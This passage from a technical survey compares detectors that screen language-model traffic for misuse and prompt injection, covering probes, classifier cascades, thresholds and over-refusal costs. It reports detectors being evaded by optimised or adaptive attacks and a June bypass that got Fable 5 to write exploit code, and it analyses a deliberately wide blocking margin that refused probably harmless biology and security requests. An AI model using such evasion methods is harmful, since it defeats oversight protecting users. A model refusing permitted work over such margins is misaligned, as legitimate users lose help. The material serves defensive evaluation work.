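Here *ψ*ₜ holds the activations from every layer at token *t*, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *k*. The score *z*ₜ is a logit, or log-odds, so zero means a 50% estimated chance of harm. In Cunningham and colleagues' example using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

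A single odd token can produce a high score, and one flag stops the whole reply. The probe is therefore trained on the average score of the last 16 tokens, *z̄*ₜ. In use, the software keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

The training labels cover whole exchanges, which causes the same problem as the whole-conversation labels in Shen and colleagues' comparison. If a harmful and a harmless exchange share an opening paragraph, ordinary training pushes the score for that paragraph towards 50%. Anthropic's remedy is to weight the error at each token by

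*u*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ).

A token with an average score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can score the shared paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, even in the exchange that later turns harmful. But a high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not used in training. They set every detector to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the small classifier previously used as the first stage and nearly as few as the larger one. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. The probe flagged more benign scientific requests, which matters if many users are scientists.

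Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. All three detectors were trained on similar data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. A text classifier has to interpret the exchange from its text, while the probe uses what the main model has already computed.

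*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found a similar difference with prompt injections. An attack optimised to fool a probe cut the probe's recall from 100% to 48% at a false-positive rate of 5%, but lowered a text classifier's recall only from 63% to 60%. This result qualifies Anthropic's claim that probes are harder to fool because internal activations are hard to manipulate. However, the attacker had full access to the model, which outsiders don't have with Claude, and did not try to fool both detectors together.

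In the final system, the probe follows every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the software combines their logits:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the weighted score is −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the reply would continue, because the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one. The exact weights don't seem to matter much, since equal weights were close to the best in testing.

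### Four systems and a misleading comparison

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. Relative compute is the cost of screening, with the separate input and output classifiers as 100.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
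| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are the most convincing result. The probe used almost no compute itself and sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

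The evidence on robustness is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the first, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different main models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and the rewards between rounds. Some of these changes made the tests harder for the later systems, because testers received sample questions and grading checklists that improved their submissions.

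Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Participants in the bounty programme didn't find one for the two-stage text cascade either, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The often-quoted fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop, compares figures from different main models, periods and traffic, and the two may not measure the same quantity. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 system, and Anthropic describes it as an increase in refusals of harmless queries. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system would have refused in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. When Anthropic rebuilt the older design for its comparison, that version refused 0.073%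 of production traffic. The fall from 0.073% to 0.050% is about a third, but those figures also come from different deployments. The final system also refused more than either of the versions just before it.

A summary from the United Nations University goes further and calls 0.05% a false-positive rate. It is a flag rate, which also includes the attacks that the system caught:

flag rate = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*).

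A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million queries. If 100 of them are real attacks, the false-positive rate is about 0.04% and precision is 20%. If 400 are real, the false-positive rate is about 0.01% and precision is 80%. When attacks are rare, the flag rate sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate, but it doesn't show how many flags are correct or how many attacks were missed.

An overall refusal rate, like an overall false-positive rate, can also hide a high rate for a small group. If 1% of queries concern chemistry or biology, and the system refuses 5% of those and no others, the overall refusal rate is 0.05%.

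### What carries over to prompt injection

Anthropic's classifiers look for weapons-related content, so their error rates are weak evidence of how well a detector would catch injections. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in almost any conversation, but whether "forward this to accounts" is an injection depends on what the user asked for. The arithmetic of a cascade still applies to injections, as do the reasons for pairing detectors that make different mistakes and for reading text in context. Jia and colleagues found that context helps when they compared tool results with the user's request. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

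Kale and Vishwanath also found that a high score for such a probe can be misleading. Researchers usually train and test injection probes on attacked runs in AgentDojo, comparing the moment after an injection arrives with other moments in the run. These moments also differ in ways other than the injection. A simple formula that used only position in the conversation and text lengths reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

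They then built harder comparisons by pairing each attack with the same moment from a clean run of the same task, and with a version containing a harmless notice formatted like the attack. Adding examples of both to the training data removed most of the false alarms. The table gives medians over six open models, in applications the probes had trained on and at the default threshold of 0.5.

| | Usual training data | With matched harmless examples |
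|---|---|---|
| Same moment without the injection, flagged | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in attack formatting, flagged | 98% | 11% |
| Second checks per million tool outputs | 315,000 | 74,000 |
| Total checking time at one second each | 88 hours | 21 hours |

The threshold also made a large difference. Kale and Vishwanath raised it until each probe flagged 1% of normal tool outputs from the training applications. The improved probe still flagged 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the usual one, and the two needed about the same number of second checks. Most of that gap came from a better way of fitting the classifier, which reached 91% with the usual data. In unfamiliar applications the two probes were nearly level, at 82% and 80%. When the threshold was based on the new application's own normal traffic, the usual probe did better, at 87% to 74%. A strict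 threshold hides most of the shortcut's effect, because the shortcut alone rarely produces a score that high.

Other published rates for injection probes vary widely. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) reports that its probes caught over 99% of injected tool messages with no false positives. Its harmless test data came from 2,156 runs, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.14% per run. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests detectors on kinds of data absent from their training. At a false-positive rate of about 3.5%, its probe caught 68% of indirect injections and a language model judge caught 46%. That false-positive rate is 70 times the flag rate of Anthropic's system.

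### Probes on very long prompts

An agent may read an entire code repository before it answers, and a probe has to reduce all those tokens to one score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied this problem at Google DeepMind using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The long test prompts surrounded a request with code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

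| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe, highest single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
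| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging token scores dilutes a short harmful request in a long prompt, just as averaging hid single malicious steps in an agent's trajectory. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the many small weights on harmless code still add up and dilute the request. Taking the highest token score avoids this, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm, and a threshold chosen on short prompts doesn't account for a prompt with a million tokens.

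Kramár and colleagues settled on computing a weighted average within each ten-token window and taking the highest result, so a single odd token has less effect and distant harmless text has none. Training on long prompts gave slightly better results but cost 22 times as much.

The linear probe with a running average is the one in the table most similar to Anthropic's probe. Anthropic trained its probe differently and read all layers instead of one, so the 13.6% may not apply to Anthropic's probe. But Cunningham and colleagues cut their offline test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so those tests don't rule out the same problem.

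The ten-token-window probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. A prompt with a low probe score passes, a prompt with a high score is flagged, and only those in between go to a language model. This avoids running the language model on obvious cases, but it also lets the probe flag a prompt that the language model hasn't checked. In Anthropic's design, by contrast, the classifier checks everything the probe marks as suspicious. When Kramár and colleagues sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either detector alone. The error bars were wide, so the cost saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

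### Picking the threshold

An operator needs a large sample of its own benign traffic to set the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, 10,000 benign tool results would produce about five false alarms, too few to distinguish 0.05% reliably from 0.1%. A sample of 100,000 would produce about 50. If one tool result in 10,000 contains an injection, the larger sample would also include around ten real attacks, so somebody has to read the flagged items before counting them as false alarms. The operator should then test the threshold on a fresh sample, because reusing the first one makes the detector look better than it is, as Liu points out.

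The miss rate has to come from a collection of attacks, and the two costs from the operator's own business. The average cost of a miss is lower than the cost of a successful attack, because the main model ignores many injections. Suppose a successful injection costs $20,000 and the main model obeys one in 20. A miss then costs $1,000 on average. A false alarm costs $2, mostly in reviewing time. For *N* items, the expected cost is

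*N* × [*b* × miss rate × $1,000 + (1 − *b*) × *f* × $2].

For the platform with 1,000,000 tool results a day and 100 injections, hypothetical test results might look like this.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | FPR | Flags to review | Expected daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40 | 0.005% | 110 | $40,100 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.02% | 280 | $20,400 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.05% | 590 | $11,000 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 0.2% | 2,100 | $9,000 |
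| 0.50 | 2 | 1% | 10,100 | $22,000 |

The cheapest threshold is 0.70. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 catches five more attacks, which saves $5,000, but adds 1,500 false alarms, which cost $3,000. Lowering it again to 0.50 would save another $3,000 in missed attacks but add $16,000 in false alarm costs.

If the reviewers can handle only 600 flags a day, though, the operator has to use 0.90. A backlog would be worse than the figures in the table, because real attacks would wait in it among the false alarms. A second automatic check could make the lower threshold workable. If it cleared 90% of the false alarms at 0.70 and wrongly cleared two of the 95 attacks, the reviewers would receive about 290 flags, and the expected cost would fall to $7,400 plus the cost of the check. At one second per item, checking all 2,100 flags would take 35 minutes.

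Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds in a similar way, but weighted error rates instead of individual errors. On the data they used for this, they gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, those weights treat a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who finds it hard to say how much worse a miss is can calculate the ratio implied by a proposed threshold and judge whether it is reasonable. The ratio should change with the main model's abilities. For example, Anthropic accepted more false alarms with Claude Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyberattacks.

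Some benign prompts score so high that raising the threshold enough to clear them would also let many attacks through. Shire and Kim collected benign prompts about security and related subjects, and in one training run their DeBERTa classifier gave 32% of them an attack probability of at least 0.9. Training on 419 extra harmless examples cut false alarms on similar handwritten prompts from 48% to 0.1%, but left the rate on prompts from public collections at 31%. An operator with many users who write about these subjects should measure the false-positive rate on those users' prompts separately and try training on examples from their traffic, which Shire and Kim didn't test.

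A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, but rewording its prompt has much the same effect. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, one judge caught from 11% to 93% of indirect injections depending on the prompt, while its false-positive rate went from 1.4% to 18.9%. Changing the prompt therefore requires measuring both rates again, just as changing a threshold would.

A retrained detector needs a new threshold. Shire and Kim trained their DeBERTa classifier five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The five versions performed about equally well at their own thresholds, but an operator who kept the old threshold after retraining could get a very different flag rate.

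## Deciding what a flag does and counting the cost of false alarms

In the last example, a false alarm cost $2 because a flag only sent the item to a reviewer. But a flag can trigger much more than a review, and the same mistake can make someone lose a few minutes or their whole account, depending on what the software does next.

### From a log entry to a ban

| Response to a flag | If the item was harmless | If the attack was real |
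|---|---|---|
| Log it for review | A reviewer loses a few minutes | The harm has usually happened before anyone reads the log |
| Warn the main model | The model may distrust guidance it needed | The model may obey the attack anyway |
| Delete the suspect text | The user loses real content and may not notice | The attack disappears, along with any genuine text around it |
| Block the action and let the agent retry | The agent loses time or takes a detour | The planted text is still in the context, so the agent may try again |
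| Fall back to a weaker model | The user gets a worse answer | The attacker gets only the help that the weaker model can give |
| Refuse | The user gets no answer | The attacker learns that this wording fails and can try another |
| Suspend the account | The customer loses access until an appeal succeeds | The attacker has to find another account |

Some of these responses suit only one kind of attack. Falling back to a weaker model limits what a malicious user can learn, but it does little against prompt injection, because the weaker model reads the same planted text and may be easier to hijack. Suspending an account after an indirect injection punishes the victim. When auto mode blocks an action, it lets the agent look for another route, which makes sense if an honest agent went too far but less sense if a user is probing for a wording that works.

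The response also changes the best threshold. Let *e* be the share of flagged attacks that the response actually stops, *M* the average cost of an attack that gets through, and *A* the cost of a false alarm. With recall *r*, base rate *b* and false-positive rate *f*, the expected cost for *N* items is

*N* × [*b*(1 − *re*)*M* + (1 − *b*)*fA*].

The earlier example had *M* = $1,000, *A* = $2 and *e* = 1, and its cheapest threshold was 0.70. If the software instead deletes flagged text and each wrong deletion costs $20, the cheapest threshold rises to 0.90, which costs about $20,000 a day. If the software warns the main model instead, each needless warning might cost only $0.10, so the operator could lower the threshold to 0.50 and flag far more text. Warnings would cost less overall than deletion only if they stopped at least 83% of the attacks they were attached to.

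### When the software deletes the text

In October 2026, Dhouib and colleagues measured the effect of deleting flagged tool results, as a comparison for RAISED, their method of training the main model to resist injections. Prompt Guard 2 scored every tool result, and the software replaced the whole of any flagged result with a short notice that the data was omitted because of a prompt injection. The table shows each rate for three open models with and without this filter.

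| Main model | Test set | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | AgentDojo | 39.5% → 16.1% | 64.0% → 42.9% | 84.5% → 84.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | AgentDyn | 53.4% → 37.9% | 55.5% → 34.1% | 61.7% → 60.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | AgentDojo | 11.7% → 5.7% | 39.9% → 35.2% | 48.5% → 49.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | AgentDyn | 17.6% → 12.8% | 19.6% → 15.7% | 25.0% → 25.0% |
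| Qwen3.8 27B | AgentDojo | 5.8% → 2.7% | 80.0% → 58.6% | 88.7% → 88.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | AgentDyn | 4.2% → 3.3% | 64.8% → 47.7% | 66.7% → 66.7% |

False alarms had almost no effect on task performance here. When there were no attacks, the agents completed nearly the same share of tasks with the filter as without it. On five further sets of harmless tool-use tasks, Gemma's and Qwen's scores didn't change, and Nemotron's changed by at most 1.5 points.

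The damage came from correct flags. A tool result that contains an injection usually also contains the email or record the user asked about, and the software deleted both. An operator who counts only false positives would miss this loss.

How much harm deletion does depends on the main model. On AgentDojo, Gemma completed about 0.9 fewer tasks for every attack that deletion stopped. Qwen already ignored most of the injections, so it lost about seven tasks per attack stopped, and about 19 on AgentDyn. Losing seven tasks might still be worthwhile if it prevents a password from being stolen. But the tradeoff gets worse as main models get better at resisting injections, because there are fewer successful attacks to prevent while the deleted content is as useful as before. Deletion also lets anyone who can write on a page hide it from the agent by planting an injection, even one the agent would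 never have obeyed.

Deletion helps only when the detector flags the attack. On InjecAgent, another set of simulated tool results, the filter hardly changed how often the basic attacks worked on Nemotron (26.7% before, 24.7% after). In the enhanced version, which adds an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions, the rate fell from 33.7% to 0.2%. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to recognise that kind of order. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the filter would probably succeed more often than these rates.

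The same tests give some indirect evidence about warnings. In one comparison, the software put markers around every tool result and told the model not to follow instructions inside them, without using a detector. With Qwen, this worked better than deletion on AgentDojo, with attacks succeeding 0.9% of the time and the agent completing 85.4% of its tasks under attack. With Gemma, attacks succeeded slightly more often than with no defence, so a warning that works on one model may not work on another.

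A model can also learn to distrust tool results too much. Dhouib and colleagues describe seven harmless tasks in which Gemma had to act on information from a tool, such as entering a verification code from an email. The original model finished all seven. A version given ordinary fine-tuning against injections finished none, and a version trained with SecAlign++, an established method, finished three. Dhouib and colleagues picked these tasks to illustrate the failure, so the results don't show how common it is. The cause was training rather than warnings, but a detector that attaches a warning to every third tool result might have a similar effect.

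### Harmless prompts with attack words

Prompt Guard 2 caused few false alarms in those tests partly because the harmless tool results rarely looked like attacks. To measure over-defence, researchers build sets of harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

One of these is NotInject, which Li and Liu created along with PIGuard. It has three groups of 113 harmless prompts, containing one, two and three words common in injections, respectively. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, September 2026) reported how often eight safety models flagged these prompts.

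| Safety model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% (2 prompts) | 5.31% (6) | 10.62% (12) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% (1) | 3.54% (4) |
| WildGuard | 0.88% (1) | 0.88% (1) | 2.65% (3) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% (3) |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% (2) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% (1) |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

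Granite's rise from 2 flagged prompts to 12 is unlikely to be due to chance. The other increases come from only one to four prompts each, so the order of the models in the middle of the table means little.

A higher threshold would remove some of these false alarms but not others. Granite's 12 false alarms had an average confidence of 71%, whereas Llama Guard 4's three had a confidence of about 90%.

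NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector can get a perfect zero in this table by never flagging anything. On the paper's tests of harmful content, two of the three ShieldGemma sizes had the lowest average F1 of all the models, about 0.35, and LLaDA-Guard had the highest, at 0.85.

LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own model, and it works differently from the others. It hides parts of the text *x* and measures how well it can reconstruct them on the assumption that the text is unsafe, then on the assumption that it is safe:

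*s* = log *p*(*x* | unsafe) − log *p*(*x* | safe).

LLaDA-Guard flags the text if its score *s* is above zero. Every part of the text can contribute to the score, which should make it harder for one alarming word to decide the result. The NotInject results don't prove that this is why LLaDA-Guard did well, since the conventional ShieldGemma also flagged nothing.

These models detect harmful content in general rather than injections specifically, which probably explains why words like "ignore" triggered so few false alarms in most of them. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous (such as how to kill a mosquito), WildGuard flagged 23% and LLaDA-Guard 12%. Over-defence depends on which words a detector has learned to treat as suspicious, so an operator needs a test set that matches the detector's purpose.

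### Harmless prompts from real users

NotInject's prompts also all come from one language model, which wrote them around a list of words. PIDS-Bench, the September 2026 benchmark by Shire and Kim, has 1,472 harmless prompts. Of these, 600 are handwritten examples on subjects such as security education, guardrail design and fiction. The other 872 come from three public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAssistant and Dolly. A topic filter selected prompts about security, system prompts and related subjects, regardless of whether any detector flagged them.

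The table shows seven detectors, each at a threshold of 0.5 or its default setting. The F1 scores come from a separate test of attacks and ordinary prompts. They favour the first three detectors because Shire and Kim trained those three.

| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Public prompts flagged | Handwritten prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.97 | 46% | 33% |
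| DistilBERT | 0.98 | 46% | 48% |
| DeBERTa | 0.99 | 31% | 48% |
| Protect AI's detector | 0.90 | 8% | 41% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.80 | 83% | 77% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.54 | 10% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.57 | 24% | 10% |

A simple list of suspicious phrases caught only 3.5% of attacks but flagged 23% of the harmless prompts. Security vocabulary alone causes some false alarms.

The ranking depends on where the prompts came from. Protect AI's detector does poorly on the handwritten prompts but is the best of the seven on the public ones, while Llama Guard does better on the handwritten ones. Shire and Kim point out that neither column predicts how the detectors would perform in a real service, because both sets consist of prompts chosen to be difficult.

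The source of the prompts matters even more after retraining. The 419 extra harmless examples mentioned earlier nearly eliminated DeBERTa's false alarms on handwritten prompts but did not reduce them on public ones. DistilBERT's false alarm rate fell from 48% to 1% on handwritten prompts but only from 46% to 39% on public ones. Shire and Kim then varied the number of extra examples between 100 and 419 and found no trend on the public prompts. The extra examples resembled the handwritten test prompts, so the detectors apparently learned to recognise that style of harmless text.

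Part of the reason is how real users phrase things. Shire and Kim tagged the public prompts that gave explicit instructions, for example by assigning the model a persona or telling it to run a command. DeBERTa flagged 59% of these and 25% of the rest. The rate also varied by collection, with DeBERTa flagging 37% of the prompts from LMSYS, 18% from OpenAssistant and 5% from Dolly. Phrasing and source each still correlated with flagging after they controlled for the other, with partial correlations of 0.25 for phrasing and 0.17 for source.

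A language model had rewritten all the harmless training texts taken from public collections, so the detectors may never have seen ordinary people's unedited requests labelled as harmless. This is another possible reason for the gap, though the study didn't test it. Mislabelled prompts can't explain much of the gap, because two annotators checked 200 of the harmless prompts and agreed on 199.

The format of the text can also cause false alarms. When Shire and Kim wrapped harmless prompts from the same collection in JSON, a format many tools return, DeBERTa flagged 72% of them. An authoritative-looking prefix raised this to 92%.

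Changing the threshold did not solve the problem for any of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained. With F1 held at 0.95 or above, DeBERTa's lowest false-alarm rate on the public prompts averaged 23%. The obvious next step is to retrain on harmless examples from the same kinds of source as the real traffic, but nobody has yet shown whether that works. Until someone does, it is risky for a company to test for over-defence with prompts its own staff wrote. If the staff also wrote the extra training examples, the test could produce almost no false alarms while a third of similar prompts from real users still triggered the detector.

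### Claude Fable 5's deliberate false alarms

Shire and Kim's false alarms were unintended, but Anthropic chose to accept some with Claude Fable 5. The classifiers in that deployment, like the company's earlier weapons classifiers, screen for misuse rather than prompt injection. Still, no other deployment has such a well-documented history of choosing what a flag does and dealing with the consequences.

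On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training another model on its answers) to a less capable model. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester.

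Like any flag rate, that figure includes correct flags as well as false alarms. It also counts sessions, not requests. If 5% of sessions had one fallback each and the average session contained 20 requests, only 0.25% of requests would have triggered a fallback. The rate could have been far higher for people who work on viruses or network security all day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes which cybersecurity requests the company's classifiers blocked. They blocked clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic also set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless. It calls this extra band a safety margin, and Fable 5's was much wider than that of any earlier launch.

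The margin catches dangerous requests that the classifier scores slightly too low. It also reduces what a jailbreak can achieve, because many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the boundary, and with a wide margin the requests there are nearly harmless.

Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four groups to decide whether to allow, monitor or block them, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). Monitoring is the least disruptive response for an honest user, who may never notice it.

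### The June bypass

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationalities. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

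Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. Several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier against the reported technique. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

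The 99% applies to one known technique, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the classifier catches overall. Anthropic reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong against attackers, but it gave no figure for the increase in false alarms, which a user would also want to know.

Fable 5 sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities, so for this task a flag may have made little difference to either an attacker or an honest programmer. The extra false alarms would have done more harm in difficult debugging work, where the gap between the two models presumably mattered. If the new classifier helped to bring Fable 5 back, that probably benefited users far more than the direct protection did.

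Anthropic also promised to notify users when the classifier blocked a request, which is an easy way to reduce the harm from a fallback. A programmer who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote the answer may trust it too much, or spend an hour working out why the model has become worse. Tech Jack Solutions' *Three Stakeholders, One Safeguard Update* reports that making the classifiers visible ended the complaints about silent downgrades. Developers still complained about false positives, and there was still no independent evaluation of the classifier.

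### Fewer fallbacks for biology

Biologists had even more reason to complain. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch and expected this to frustrate legitimate users. A question about a blood test could trigger the same fallback as a question about a pathogen.

The company's reason was that useful and dangerous biology often involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom, in which scientists isolated the components that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. A classifier can't easily infer the purpose of such a project from one request. Anthropic's tests also indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user substantial help that was unavailable elsewhere.

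In August, Anthropic narrowed what the classifier flags by rewriting its constitution to spell out harmless uses in detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, Anthropic generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and sensitive research. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

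Raising the threshold lets through everything that scores just below the new cutoff, harmless or not. With more detailed rules, the classifier can instead learn to give a lower score to a question about symptoms and still give a high one to a question about making a virus more infectious. Anthropic published no miss rate from before or after it rewrote its rules, so it is unclear whether the new classifier also misses more attacks.

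The 85% figure also counts all fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. Some are deliberate, such as those still triggered by virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update mostly helped patients, students and doctors, and the researchers who could have made the best use of a stronger model gained the least.

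They did gain a better fallback, since by August biology requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Improving the weaker model reduces the harm from every false alarm without changing the classifier, but it also gives more help to anyone flagged correctly.

For professionals, Anthropic checks the person as well as the request. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved users access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. In cybersecurity, the restricted release of Mythos 5 served a similar purpose for selected defenders and infrastructure providers. A classifier can reasonably allow more when the user is a verified vaccine laboratory. But verification makes an account more valuable to steal, and it favours people with an institution behind them. A student or a volunteer who maintains open-source software may have trouble qualifying.

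These figures may not apply to Fable 5.2, the version in general use in late 2026. A more capable model may need a wider margin, and Anthropic accepted more false alarms with Fable 5.1 for that reason. The 85% figure describes one change to one classifier in August, and the launch figure of under 5% is older.

### Who pays for the margin

Anthropic's main argument is that the wide margin allowed an earlier release. Otherwise, it would have held back Fable 5 for weeks or months while its researchers refined the biology classifier, and people who wanted help with law, accounting or ordinary programming would have waited because of a problem unrelated to their work. The fallback strengthens this argument, because biologists whose questions went to Opus got the same model they would have used if Anthropic had delayed the launch.

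This defence works less well for the June retraining. Programmers were already using Fable 5 when the new classifier began to interrupt routine debugging, so they lost something they had relied on. The defence also weakens with time, because a margin that lasts a few weeks while researchers improve the classifier is easier to defend than one that lasts a year.

The users object that the margin stops the wrong people. Someone defending a hospital's network will usually describe the task openly, get flagged and lose an afternoon. An attacker can disguise the request or switch to another company's model, so the classifier may slow down the defence without stopping the attack.

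The strength of this objection depends on what other models can do. It seems right for the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, since Anthropic showed that weaker models could find them. It fails for tasks that only the strongest models can manage, because the attacker then has no other model to use. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks already gives a jailbreak a low score for capability gain if widely available tools can do the same thing. The company could apply the same test to its false alarms and stop blocking requests that other models answer just as well. It would then have to test rival models regularly, and its safeguards would gradually loosen as those models improved. That might be a bad outcome if every developer reasoned the same way.

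The two sides can't settle the argument with the published numbers. Nobody has reported what share of Fable 5's fallbacks were mistakes, or how that share differs between a security team and the average user. Nobody has counted the vulnerabilities that went unpatched for longer because a defender's request was blocked, the users who gave up or changed provider, or the attackers the margin stopped. Similar figures are missing for the other responses to a flag. Wrongful suspensions lead to appeals, which can be counted, but when software deletes a harmless paragraph from an email, the user may never find out that it existed.

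Some of these harms would be fairly easy to estimate. A provider could take a random sample of fallbacks, ask specialists which requests were harmless, and have both models answer those. The difference in quality would show how much each false alarm harmed the user, at least for users who stayed to read the answer.

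## Testing what the detector misses and keeping it current

Reviewers can find false alarms by reading what the detector flagged. Missed attacks are harder to count because they are mixed in with millions of ordinary messages that weren't flagged either. Developers therefore usually estimate the miss rate by running the detector on a collection of known attacks, but this estimate tends to be too low.

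### Why scores on known attacks are too high

A fixed test set contains only the attacks its compilers had thought of, but a real attacker can see one attempt fail and try another. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded over 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

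Test collections also have less variety than their size suggests. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, the roughly 35,000 test cases in BIPIA come from about 50 attack templates, so a detector that recognises one template may get hundreds of cases right. Attacks written by hundreds of people are harder to resist. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the emails from their LLMail-Inject contest on models that weren't used in the contest, 32% succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, even though nobody had adapted the emails to it. Under 5% of attacks had succeeded against that model on earlier benchmarks.

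Test data can also leak into training without any copied examples if the two share a style. *When Benchmarks Lie* trained probes on 18 datasets and tested them with ordinary cross-validation, which holds back some examples from every dataset, and with a stricter method that holds back a whole dataset. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC 8 to 16.5 percentage points higher, depending on the model. A separate classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a probe can score well partly by learning which datasets contain the attacks.

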